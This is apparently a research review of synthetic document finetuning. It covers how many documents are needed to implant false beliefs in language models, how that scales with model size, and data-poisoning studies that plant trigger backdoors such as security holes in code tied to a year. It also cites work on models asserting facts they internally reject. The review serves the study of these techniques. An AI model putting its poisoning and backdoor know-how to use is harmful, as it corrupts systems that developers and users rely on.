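log-odds of belief = prior log-odds + accumulated evidence

The numbers in the next table are invented. Both claims receive the same evidence from the same number of documents, and only the prior differs.

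| | 2,000 documents | 10,000 documents | 40,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Belief with a prior of −3 | 73% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Belief with a prior of −9 | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |

Belief in the plausible claim has almost levelled off by 10,000 documents, while belief in the implausible one rises mostly after that. Neither curve requires any change in how the model learns. The last 30,000 documents add 3 units of evidence for each claim, which raises belief in the implausible claim by 61 percentage points and belief in the plausible one by about 2.

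The same model can explain why scores rise later on a strict test than on an easy one. The context comparison describes the true account in detail, which is evidence against the implanted claim. If this evidence subtracts 6 units, a claim with a prior of −3 scores as if its prior were −9, as in the bottom row of the table. A claim with a prior of −9 scores as if its prior were −15, reaching only 0.7% even with 40,000 documents. This resembles the measured pattern, in which plausible claims' scores on the context comparison were still rising at 40,000 documents. The model also fits Wang and colleagues' near-zero score for the claim that reviewers skip certain code comments.

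Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a model of this form on a different way of changing behaviour. They put up to 128 examples in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, each showing an assistant that answered questions in line with a certain personality, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. Their formula is:

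log-odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples, and γ and α are fitted constants. Because the exponent is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity directly, which in their theory changes the prior. The effects of this change and of the examples were additive. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

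This supports treating belief as the sum of a prior and evidence, but only for text in a prompt. Finetuning changes the weights, so it may not follow the same rule.

If it did, the number of documents needed to reach 50% would rise very steeply as the prior fell. Solving the formula for log-odds of 0 gives:

N = (−b ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

The invented evidence in the table roughly follows this formula with an exponent of 0.3. On that curve, a claim with a prior of −3 would reach 50% at about 700 documents, one with a prior of −9 at about 28,000, and one with a prior of −12 at about 73,000. A researcher who stopped at 40,000 documents might conclude that the last claim cannot be implanted.

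### How well the prior predicts success

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model's view of a claim before finetuning predicts how well the documents implant belief in it. They tried two measures of this prior on all 24 claims. The original model's rating of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a fairly weak predictor. The log-probability the original model gave to the false answer on the multiple-choice test predicted much better, with r² near 0.6 for most belief measures.

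The caption to the results gives the values as r², and an r² of 0.6 would mean that the prior accounts for about 60% of the variation between claims. If the values are really correlation coefficients (r), the share is only about 36%. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 24 claims. With that sample, a measured r² of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

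Some of this relationship would appear even if the documents did nothing, because a language model that already favoured a false claim, such as one about events after its knowledge cutoff, would still favour it afterwards. The simple model also predicts that one extra unit of prior log-odds adds exactly one unit to the final log-odds, but Slocum and colleagues do not report whether it does.

A small independent study measured the change in belief instead. It finetuned Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on three egregious claims, then used probes to estimate how probable each model considered a set of statements. For each claim, the set included 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of those, and 20 unrelated statements.

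Among the related statements, probabilities near 0% or 100% shifted more than those near 50%, and they moved towards the middle. If every statement's log-odds had shifted by the same amount, the probabilities near 50% would have moved most. For example, a shift of 2 would raise a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 1% only to 7%.

Part of this movement may be a measurement artifact. Finetuning on false claims made the probes worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods. The gap between the average probabilities for the two groups fell from 0.86–0.88 to 0.67–0.79, which would pull extreme values towards the middle whatever the claim. Extreme measurements also tend to be less extreme when repeated. But unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, so these two effects probably don't explain all of the movement.

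A constant shift fits the study's results for the three implanted claims better than its results for the related statements. The last column gives the reported probabilities as log-odds.

| Implanted claim | Model | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions for baking cakes | 3B | 27% | 80% | +2.4 |
| | 8B | 9% | 47% | +2.2 |
| Discovery of a new dwarf planet | 3B | 94% | 99% | +1.8 |
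| | 8B | 85% | 94% | +1.0 |
| Arithmetic that depends on location | 3B | 68% | 89% | +1.3 |
| | 8B | 40% | 94% | +3.2 |

The largest change is about eleven times the smallest in percentage points, but only about three times in log-odds. A constant log-odds shift of 2 would predict all six final values to within 11 percentage points. The shifts should not be exactly equal anyway, because the corpora contained 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 documents. Six probe readings are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the implanted claims follow the pattern of the related statements.

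Finetuning might weaken the prior as well as add evidence. In the invented example, suppose that 10,000 documents also shrank the prior by a third, from −9 to −6. The log-odds would be −6 + 7 = 1, and belief would be 73% instead of 12%. That would help low-prior claims more than high-prior ones, as the study found for related statements.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) also found, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, that training affects a model more when the text is surprising. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, the model was more likely to describe sand or polluted water as vermilion. This kind of spread was common when the model, before training, had given the keyword in the text a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and rare above that. The pattern held for PaLM 2,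 Gemma and Llama models.

The result concerns a word appearing where it does not belong, so it is better evidence about salience than about belief. It also suggests a way to reduce salience. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts to include intermediate ideas that made the keyword less surprising, the spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. The supporting reasons in a universe context may have a similar effect.

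The mathematics of next-word training gives some support to the idea that training shifts unlikely claims by equal amounts. When a model gives the correct next word a probability p, the training signal that raises that word's score is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 for a word with log-odds of −3 and 0.9999 for one with log-odds of −9, so two unlikely claims get almost the same signal. The factor is only 0.02 once p reaches 98%.

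Slocum and colleagues gave their finetuned models a persuasive prompt that stated the implanted claim. The prompt slightly increased belief in subtle claims and in claims about events before the cutoff, but it significantly reduced belief in egregious ones. The simple model cannot explain this reduction, because it predicts that more evidence for a claim should raise belief, or at least not lower it. Perhaps an explicit statement of an absurd claim leads the finetuned model to examine it.

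### Three causes of a plateau

A belief score can stop rising because the test is at its ceiling, because new documents repeat what earlier ones taught, or because the model still has contrary knowledge that the documents do not displace. The right remedy depends on the cause. More documents of the same kind may still strengthen the belief when the test is at its ceiling, but they would add little when they repeat what earlier ones taught.

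| Cause | Experiment | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Test at its ceiling | Score the same models on a harder test | The harder score still rises with more documents |
| Repetitive documents | Replace part of the corpus with documents that give new reasons for the claim, keeping the total the same | Belief rises, although more documents of the old kind had no effect |
| Contrary knowledge | Ask the same questions with and without a reminder of the truth | Belief drops sharply with the reminder, and more documents do not reduce the drop |

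The ceiling is the best-supported explanation for plausible claims, because their scores level off on the easier tests but not on the context comparison. Researchers could check for a ceiling without a new test by recording the probabilities the model assigns to the two multiple-choice answers, which can keep changing after the score has stopped.

Repetition among the documents limits the total evidence, so the height of the plateau depends on the prior. If the evidence could never exceed 10 in the invented example, belief would level off at 99.9% for a claim with a prior of −3, 73% for one at −9 and 12% for one at −12. EntiGraph's mathematical model levels off for a related reason, because new documents eventually add no new relations. If a model already predicted the claim with near certainty in documents it had never seen, that would be a direct sign of repetition, and further documents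 of that kind would provide almost no training signal.

The compute-controlled runs provide indirect evidence. For plausible claims, repeating 2,000 documents worked about as well as training on 40,000 different ones, so the other 38,000 apparently added little that the tests could detect. For egregious claims, the extra documents helped, so the first 2,000 had not supplied all the useful evidence.

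Contrary knowledge is a more likely obstacle for egregious claims. After finetuning, Slocum and colleagues' truth probes usually classified the original belief as false, but not when the implanted claim was among the most egregious. The documents seem to have replaced the old belief in most cases but left it partly in place for the most egregious claims.

A model can retain contrary knowledge and still answer in line with the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, on the cake claim. In one response it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. They also extended its reasoning to as many as about 1,200 tokens and prompted it to look for contradictions with other facts. Across six claims, longer reasoning had a negligible effect on belief. Only two of the six were egregious, though, so the average could hide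 a drop in belief for those two.

Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false" in a model's intermediate layers. Their method could help to show whether belief levels off because of contrary knowledge or because the documents are repetitive. Researchers could apply it to models trained on 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about an egregious claim. If belief levelled off while these words stayed common, contrary knowledge would be the likely cause. If the words had disappeared and belief was still below the ceiling, repetitive documents would be the more likely cause.

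## Belief strength across model sizes when the documents stay the same

Larger models usually know more, so a false claim conflicts with more of what they know. If the same documents implanted weaker beliefs as models grew, results from small models would overstate how well synthetic document finetuning works on the most capable ones. Wang et al. and Slocum et al. both looked for such a decline, but found that belief stayed about the same or became stronger in larger or more capable models.

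| Study | Models | Claims | Training text | Belief in larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 (new) | Egregious | Documents | Roughly constant overall |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT models | Egregious | Documents, as an assistant's replies | Roughly constant overall |
| Wang and colleagues | Models that differ only in scale | Egregious | Documents | Roughly constant overall |
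| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 | Two egregious, two subtle, two before the cutoff | Documents | Flat on the open-ended test, rising on the other two |
| Slocum and colleagues | GPT-4.1 series | Probably the same six | Chats | Rising |

### Egregious claims in Claude, GPT and a controlled set of models

Wang and colleagues studied this question using only egregious claims, which a knowledgeable model has most reason to reject, so resistance should show up there first. In their main comparison, overall belief stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability. This gives them tentative hope that the trend will continue.

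A more capable model is not necessarily larger, though. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, and Haiku 3.5 belongs to a later generation than Haiku 3, so the two may differ in training data and methods as well as size. A later model might learn more from each document but also be better at spotting a false one, and these effects could cancel out.

The models that differ only in scale avoid this problem because they share an architecture and a pretraining corpus, so all of them were trained on the same recipes and the same physics. For these models, as for the Claude and GPT models, scores on the multiple-choice test and the context comparison stayed flat or rose with model size.

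The flat curves on the context comparison are weaker evidence than those on the multiple-choice test. When finetuned models saw both accounts, they often recognised egregious claims as false, and a score already near zero cannot fall much further. The curve could look just as flat even if larger models were far more certain that gravity does not follow an inverse-cube law. On the multiple-choice test, finetuned models tended to choose the implanted answer, so their scores could have fallen as model size increased, but they did not.

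The statement about flat or rising curves does not cover the open-ended test or the quiz. Scores on one of those may have fallen in some comparison while overall belief stayed roughly constant. Wang and colleagues also don't say in their text how large the models in the controlled set were or how much any score rose.

### Open models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters

Slocum and colleagues tested more kinds of claim and used models of known size. They implanted six claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested Qwen 3 models both with and without lengthy reasoning before the answer.

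On the open-ended test, belief hardly changed with model size, but scores were already near the maximum. On the multiple-choice test and the context comparison, larger models chose the implanted claim more often. Slocum and colleagues suspect that larger models generalise better from small amounts of finetuning data.

Elsewhere in the paper, they use this result to justify implanting 40 claims at once in Llama 3.1 8B rather than in a larger model.

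Model size has a different effect when claims appear in a prompt, even in two of the same families. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were less likely to go along with beliefs expressed in the prompt, while size made little difference in Qwen 3 models. A model's resistance to a claim in its prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to the same claim in training documents. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 12 models and found no consistent relationship between parameter count and how firmly a model holds the beliefs it already has.

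### Whether the rise is a rise in belief

Some of the rise could come from small models having difficulty with the tests. In the context comparison, a model must read two long accounts and reason about which is true. A model with 1 billion parameters may fail to follow them and answer nearly at random, which pulls every score towards 50%.

Suppose a small and a large model hold the same beliefs. If they always followed the question, both would side with the implanted claim 90% of the time for the four more plausible claims and 10% of the time for the two egregious ones. Now suppose the small model answers at random half the time.

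| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Four more plausible claims | 70% | 90% |
| Two egregious claims | 30% | 10% |
| Average over all six | 57% | 63% |

The average is about 7 points higher for the large model, although neither model believes anything more strongly. Plotting each category separately would reveal the problem, because the scores for egregious claims would fall as model size increased.

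Wang and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. All their claims were egregious, so random answers from weaker models should have made the curves slope downwards, but the curves didn't slope that way. However, even the weakest of their Claude models could probably follow the question, so random answers may not have been a problem in the Claude comparison.

An average over six claims can also hide resistance to the least plausible ones. If the two egregious claims each lost 15 points between the smallest and the largest model while the other four each gained 10, the average would still rise by almost 2 points.

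Models of different sizes may also choose the false answer at different rates before finetuning, which makes their final scores hard to compare. If a small model starts at 30%, a large one starts at 5%, and both reach 80% afterwards, a curve of final scores is flat. In log-odds, however, the small model has moved by 2.2 and the large one by 4.3, so the same documents had nearly twice the effect on the large model. The final score is what matters to someone who wants a model to hold a belief, but studying how models learn also requires measuring the change.

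### Training that suits one size better than another

Training on the same documents is not equivalent across model sizes, because LoRA at a fixed rank adds proportionally fewer weights to a larger model. At rank 64, the added weights equal about 6% of those in a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, which is typical of a 1-billion-parameter model, and 1.6% of those in an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix, as in a 70-billion-parameter model. If Slocum and colleagues used their standard rank throughout, the larger models took on stronger beliefs even though LoRA added proportionally fewer weights to them.

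Learning rate is harder to judge because the best rate can differ between model sizes. A rate that works well for a model with 70 billion parameters may train a much smaller one too little or too much. The smaller model would then score lower because the rate did not suit it.

This concern is real because Slocum and colleagues refined their recipe on Llama 3 70B, the largest Llama they tested. That model then showed the strongest belief of the open models, and any special fit between it and the recipe would steepen the Llama curve. A fit to that one model would not explain why scores also rose with size in other families, but a recipe that suits large models in general would.

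The comparison would be fairer if the learning rate were chosen separately for each model size, using claims left out of the final test. This would multiply the number of training runs but would not raise the cost of the documents.

Models in the same family also differ in more than parameter count. Developers often train the smaller ones on less text, or partly on the output of the larger ones. A small model may therefore have been trained on fewer cake recipes, which would weaken its prior for 350°F and make the false temperature easier to implant. This would raise the small models' scores, so it cannot explain why scores rise with model size. Of the comparisons above, only Wang and colleagues' controlled set removes differences in training data by design.

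### Differences between model families

Gemma models, and Qwen 3 models with reasoning turned off, sometimes scored about 20% lower on the multiple-choice test and the context comparison. Slocum and colleagues do not specify whether this means a drop of 20 percentage points (from 80% to 60%, for example) or a relative drop of 20% (from 80% to 64%).

Model size may explain part of this gap if they are comparing with Llama 3 70B, since the largest Gemma 3 model has only 27 billion parameters. At similar sizes they usually saw no large differences between model families, so the recipe seems to transfer fairly well without adjustment.

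They mention the lower scores for Qwen 3 only when reasoning was off. Reasoning does not seem to have helped the model recognize that the claims were false, and may have strengthened its belief. This fits what they found in Qwen3-32B's reasoning, where the model changed sides partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did change its mind about an egregious claim, it usually moved from the false version to the true one. With more plausible claims, it usually went the other way.

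Sutradhar and Roger also compared model families at nearly the same size. They repeated their experiments with claims in the prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and found trends similar to those in Qwen3-8B.

### The GPT-4.1 series

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series was the most capable family that Slocum and colleagues tested. OpenAI's finetuning service does not accept plain documents, so they trained the models on generated conversations in which an assistant reinforces the claim. Belief was strong across the series and strongest in GPT-4.1 itself, the largest model.

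These scores are hard to compare with Llama's because the format changed. When Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on chats and left out the user's side, as OpenAI's service does, belief was weaker than with documents. GPT-4.1 might therefore have scored even higher with documents. But a chat about baking temperatures looks much like a test question on the same subject, so training on chats could raise scores on direct questions without deepening the belief.

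Every model in the series had the same kind of training text, so the format is less of a problem when comparing sizes. However, OpenAI does not publish parameter counts for these models. The result shows that belief was stronger in the more capable versions, but not how much a tenfold increase in parameters would strengthen it.

Wang and colleagues' earlier GPT models received whole documents as the assistant's replies. The two GPT comparisons therefore differ in format, models and claims, so the flat result from April and the rising one from October are not evidence that newer GPT models have become easier to persuade.

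### Larger and newer models

All the models in these comparisons came out in 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 show that synthetic documents still affect newer models, including some with far more than 72 billion parameters, but most of these studies did not aim to compare model sizes.

*Propensities Please* provides the best evidence above 100 billion parameters. It found that 1,000 documents were enough to teach new facts to Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the largest model that Slocum and colleagues tested. But open-ended questions about new facts mostly test recall, so these results don't show whether Kimi would defend an egregious claim in a context comparison.

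Apollo Research trained two sizes from one family, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* does not give separate belief scores for them. It conjectures that failure to use an implanted fact in a task may occur mostly in smaller models, since larger ones tend to represent concepts in a way that depends less on the exact context. Apollo could easily test this with the two models it already uses.

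Even then, the two models are closer in size than their names suggest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model has about six times as many parameters in total, but it uses about 5 billion per token and the smaller one uses just under 4 billion. Nobody knows which count matters more for implanted beliefs. If the per-token count matters more, the two models are almost the same size, and Kimi K2.6, at about 32 billion, is within the range that Slocum and colleagues covered.

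In a comment on Apollo's post, a researcher from another team reported that Nemotron 3 120B also acted on knowledge from synthetic documents and was as capable as a version trained without them. That team trained on the documents before the final stage of chat training, whereas Apollo finetuned models that had already been through chat training. The result may therefore have come from the order of training rather than model size.

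Several other studies from 2026 used models with about 27 billion parameters. Combining them with the larger models into a single curve would be risky because their training settings differ too much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate in *Propensities Please*, and with twice its LoRA rank. Sutradhar and Roger, who used models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters, leave the effect of size to future work and warn that belief could become harder to implant in more capable models.

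### When a model states a claim without believing it

One recent experiment gives a reason not to rely on direct questions when comparing model sizes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts whose true versions the model had strongly believed. They did this in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent description of a world where the false version was true, much like a universe context. The researchers removed the instructions and descriptions before finetuning.

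Both methods produced models that gave the false answer, but the models differed in probes of their internal activity. With the coherent description, most of the finetuned models represented the false version as truer than the real one. With the instruction to assert the claim, models kept more of their belief in the truth. The first result shows that a 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 can still take on claims it initially rejected, at least as far as such probes can measure belief.

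Models trained to assert a false fact gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often when they still represented the true fact more strongly. Across 12 facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. This does not establish the cause, and the training data was not standard SDF. Still, if larger models became more likely to repeat an implanted claim while internally representing it as false, open-ended scores could stay flat despite the change.

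Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 4 31B to repeat an earlier part of their work, on wrong answers to questions. The two models come from different families and generations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size either.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) comes closer to the right design because it used synthetic documents to implant the same five false claims in models of different sizes: Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Gemma 3 1B. It studied the traces that finetuning leaves by comparing each model's internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after finetuning. The difference revealed the documents' subject in models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so greater size did not remove this kind of trace.

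The larger of the two Qwen3 models is about 19 times the size of the smaller. Researchers could run the context comparison on both models before and after finetuning and report each claim separately. This would show whether the larger model ends up with stronger beliefs and how much the documents changed them. Researchers could also use truth probes on the same models to check whether the larger one had adopted the claims or only learned to repeat them.

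## Whether larger models need fewer documents or resist more strongly

The curves of belief against model size come from fixed sets of documents, so they don't show how many documents each model needed. Two models might both score 90% after 40,000 documents even if one reached 50% after 3,000 and the other after 9,000.

The efficiency hypothesis is that larger models need fewer documents because they learn more from each one. Slocum and colleagues offer it to explain why belief rose with model size on their stricter tests. The resistance hypothesis is that larger models need more documents because their knowledge of the truth is better supported and they detect more quickly when a document contradicts it.

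*When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) gives the efficiency hypothesis a mathematical form. It proposes a law for the loss after finetuning in which the effects of model size and data multiply:

loss = A ÷ (model size^α × finetuning data^β) + E

A, E, α and β are constants fitted to each dataset. The amount of data a model needs to reach a given loss is proportional to model size^(−α ÷ β). If α were half of β, a model 100 times as large would need a tenth as much data. The paper finds that scaling depends heavily on the task and the data, so no single ratio applies everywhere. The law also has no term for the model's prior beliefs, which are central to the resistance hypothesis.

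A larger model could both learn more from each document and resist the claim more strongly. In the log-odds model of belief, the number of documents needed depends on the strength of the prior against the claim divided by the evidence each document adds. If both doubled in a larger model, it would need as many documents as a smaller one.

Whether larger models need fewer documents or resist more strongly probably depends on the claim. No model has contrary knowledge of an event after its cutoff, so larger models should learn about it from fewer documents. Even a model with 1 billion parameters has probably learned that cakes bake at 350°F, so greater size may add little resistance to a claim that contradicts this. But a large model is more likely than a small one to know how Roman concrete repairs itself. Resistance might therefore grow most with size for subtle claims and obscure events,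 rather than for the egregious claims that researchers usually use to look for it.

### The missing experiment

No published SDF study seems to have varied document count and model size together. Sutradhar and Roger's sweep over the number of training claims comes closest, but it measures trust in a tag and provides little evidence about how many documents a single claim needs.

The experiment would not cost much to prepare, because models of every size can train on the same documents. Writing 40,000 documents for each of six claims would cost $480 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training four model sizes on each claim separately would take 24 runs, and testing checkpoints from each run would show how belief grew with the number of documents. Training the largest model would account for most of the cost.

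Two studies come closer to the question by planting simple false statements in models of several sizes.

### False facts at several doses and sizes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, such as the atomic number of gold. They chose what share of the statements gave a plausible wrong answer, and the rest gave the right one. Every run took 12,000 steps.

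| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that gave the false version, across the four sizes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model |

Dose mattered far more than model size. At each of the two lower doses, results for the different model sizes were within 6 points of each other. The peak in the largest model slightly favours the hypothesis that larger models need fewer documents, and there is no sign in these figures that larger models resisted more strongly.

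However, raising the share of false statements also removed true ones, so the experiment measured the balance between two competing answers. Ordinary SDF documents never state the true answer, so the closest match is the run with only false statements. In that run, preferences began to shift after about 1,000 steps, or 100,000 tokens. That is about 2,000 tokens per subject, far below the 1 million to 5 million at which beliefs emerged in SDF. The test was also much easier, since the training statements closely resembled the questions.

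Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised or dated ones, which counts against the idea that well-supported knowledge is harder to displace. But they measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, and this difference may simply change more for common words.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 1,000 sentences per fact, models of every size preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions.

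Results from a smaller dose are more informative because the scores had not reached the maximum. With 500 sentences per fact, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but with 1,000 sentences neither did in any case. Tripling model size therefore made no visible difference to the number of sentences needed. This is the closest to a direct comparison of dose and model size for a false belief, though it covers only two small models.

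Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the false fact affected a decision. In their game, a board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about which groups of cities contain a country's capital. A fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of city and can correct one wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same sentences with the true capitals.

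| Model | Chose the false capital after true training | Chose the false capital after false training | Chose the true capital after true training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% |

Training on false documents made the smallest model choose the false capital 14.4 points more often, but the largest only 3.1 points more often. Larger models seem to resist the falsehood, repeating it on request but rarely acting on it.

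But the smallest model played the game badly even after training on true statements, which made it easier to shift towards a wrong answer. The gap nearly disappears when measured in odds. False training multiplied the odds of choosing the false capital by about 3.6 in the two smaller models and 2.8 in the largest, and this difference could be chance given the variation between runs. The effect did not consistently rise or fall with size across model families either. The increase was 10.3 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3.8 points for Kimi-Linear, which has 48 billion parameters in total.

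The training sentences were also much less varied than SDF documents. Varied documents led Llama to use an implanted claim much more widely, so they might also help larger models act on a false claim about a capital city. A study of SDF across model sizes should therefore include downstream tasks, since every model may score near the ceiling on direct questions.

### Larger models and the same dose of poisoned data

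Data poisoning experiments, which plant harmful text in a model's training data, have covered a wider range of model sizes and amounts of harmful text. Most of them teach a behaviour rather than a belief.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, finetuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One set taught models to comply with dangerous requests, another to answer questions about Joe Biden with hostility, and a third to put a security hole in code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

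Larger models usually learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same examples. After five epochs, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score for dangerous requests by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for political bias by about 0.09. (Both figures depend on the regression using natural logarithms.) For dangerous requests, the effect of model size was already significant after one epoch. The increase for the code trigger was about 0.06 and could be due to chance.

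Gemma 2 was an exception, because its larger versions apparently learned less of the first two behaviours. Bowen and colleagues don't know whether the larger versions are unusually hard to poison or the smallest one is unusually easy.

These results show that larger models learn more from the same dose, which supports the efficiency hypothesis, but they do not show how much smaller a dose a larger model needs. The scoring may also exaggerate the trend. The score for dangerous requests depends partly on how specific and convincing the answers are, so a larger model could score higher because it writes better answers once it stops refusing. The political test comes closer to measuring a belief, but a model can become hostile towards a politician without abandoning a well-established fact.

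### Fixed number or fixed share

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a given set of false documents makes up a smaller share of the training data. Larger models need more false documents if the effect depends on that share, but not if it depends on the number of false documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

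At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents each model would have needed if they had to make up the same share of the training data as in the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a fixed share of 0.0035% |
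|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model learned the behaviour from less than a twentieth of the documents that a fixed share of the training data would have required. The number needed may still have varied with model size. The experiment showed only that it was between 100 and 250 for every model, so one model could have needed more than twice as many documents as another.

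Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more efficiently, since they learned from the same number of poisoned documents despite reading over 20 times as much clean text. Their finetuning experiments weaken this argument, because raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 when finetuning Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones. If clean text dilutes poison that little, larger models could need the same number of poisoned documents without learning more efficiently.

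They also found that packing more poisoned documents into each batch raised the number needed. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text. SDF puts several synthetic documents in almost every batch, so a comparison between model sizes should use the same batches for every model.

Suppose one model has ten times as many parameters as another and was trained on ten times as many cake recipes. If the number of documents needed to implant the 450°F claim is fixed, 40,000 are enough for both models, at a cost of $80. If that number must grow in proportion to the number of recipes, the larger model needs 400,000, at a cost of $800.

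### Why a trigger is easier to teach than a false belief

The gibberish experiment is a poor guide to which of these is right. The made-up trigger phrase never appears in the clean text, so a model can't learn from that text what should follow the phrase, however much of it the model reads. The model can also learn the new behaviour without changing how it responds to anything else.

A false baking temperature has to replace the model's existing answer in every conversation about cakes. A larger set of clean text also contains more recipes at 350°F, so the share of false documents could matter for a belief even if it doesn't for a trigger. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, where true and false statements competed directly, the share of false statements had a large effect.

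Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Two other pretraining studies give some indication of how widely the Souly result applies.

The biography experiments by Gu and colleagues concern facts that are new to the model, so there is no old answer to replace. When they held the share of biographies in the training data constant and increased model size, recall stayed near zero until a certain size, then rose abruptly. The share needed for learning fell with model size, following a power law. This supports the efficiency hypothesis for new facts, at least when a model has limited room to store them. It also makes extrapolating from small models risky, since a larger model may learn well from a dose that teaches a small one almost nothing.

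The study that comes closest to testing belief is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. Without using a trigger, they planted false comparisons in 0.1% of the training text, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. After ordinary chat training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, but this effect showed no clear pattern by model size.

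All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the same share of the data was also the same number of documents, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Zhang and colleagues varied the share only for a gibberish attack, which worked at 0.001% and above for every model size. Their belief experiment used 100 million tokens for 50 factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons. That is 1 million tokens per comparison if the two sets shared the total, or 2 million if each set had its own 100 million. Either figure is close to the amount at which beliefs emerged in SDF. The lack of a trend with size is some evidence against strong resistance in larger models, but all five models were small and had trained on relatively little text.

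### Giving the model time to think

If larger models do resist, they would probably do it by reasoning about the claim with the help of everything else they know. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had a negligible effect on implanted beliefs with all four of the methods that Slocum and colleagues tried:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles
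- telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day
- forcing it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens

The result was the same for egregious claims alone, so the average over six claims did not mask a collapse in the least plausible ones. Longer reasoning also had little effect on the context comparison.

The model switched beliefs while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, perhaps because reasoning training seldom rewards models for questioning something they already believe.

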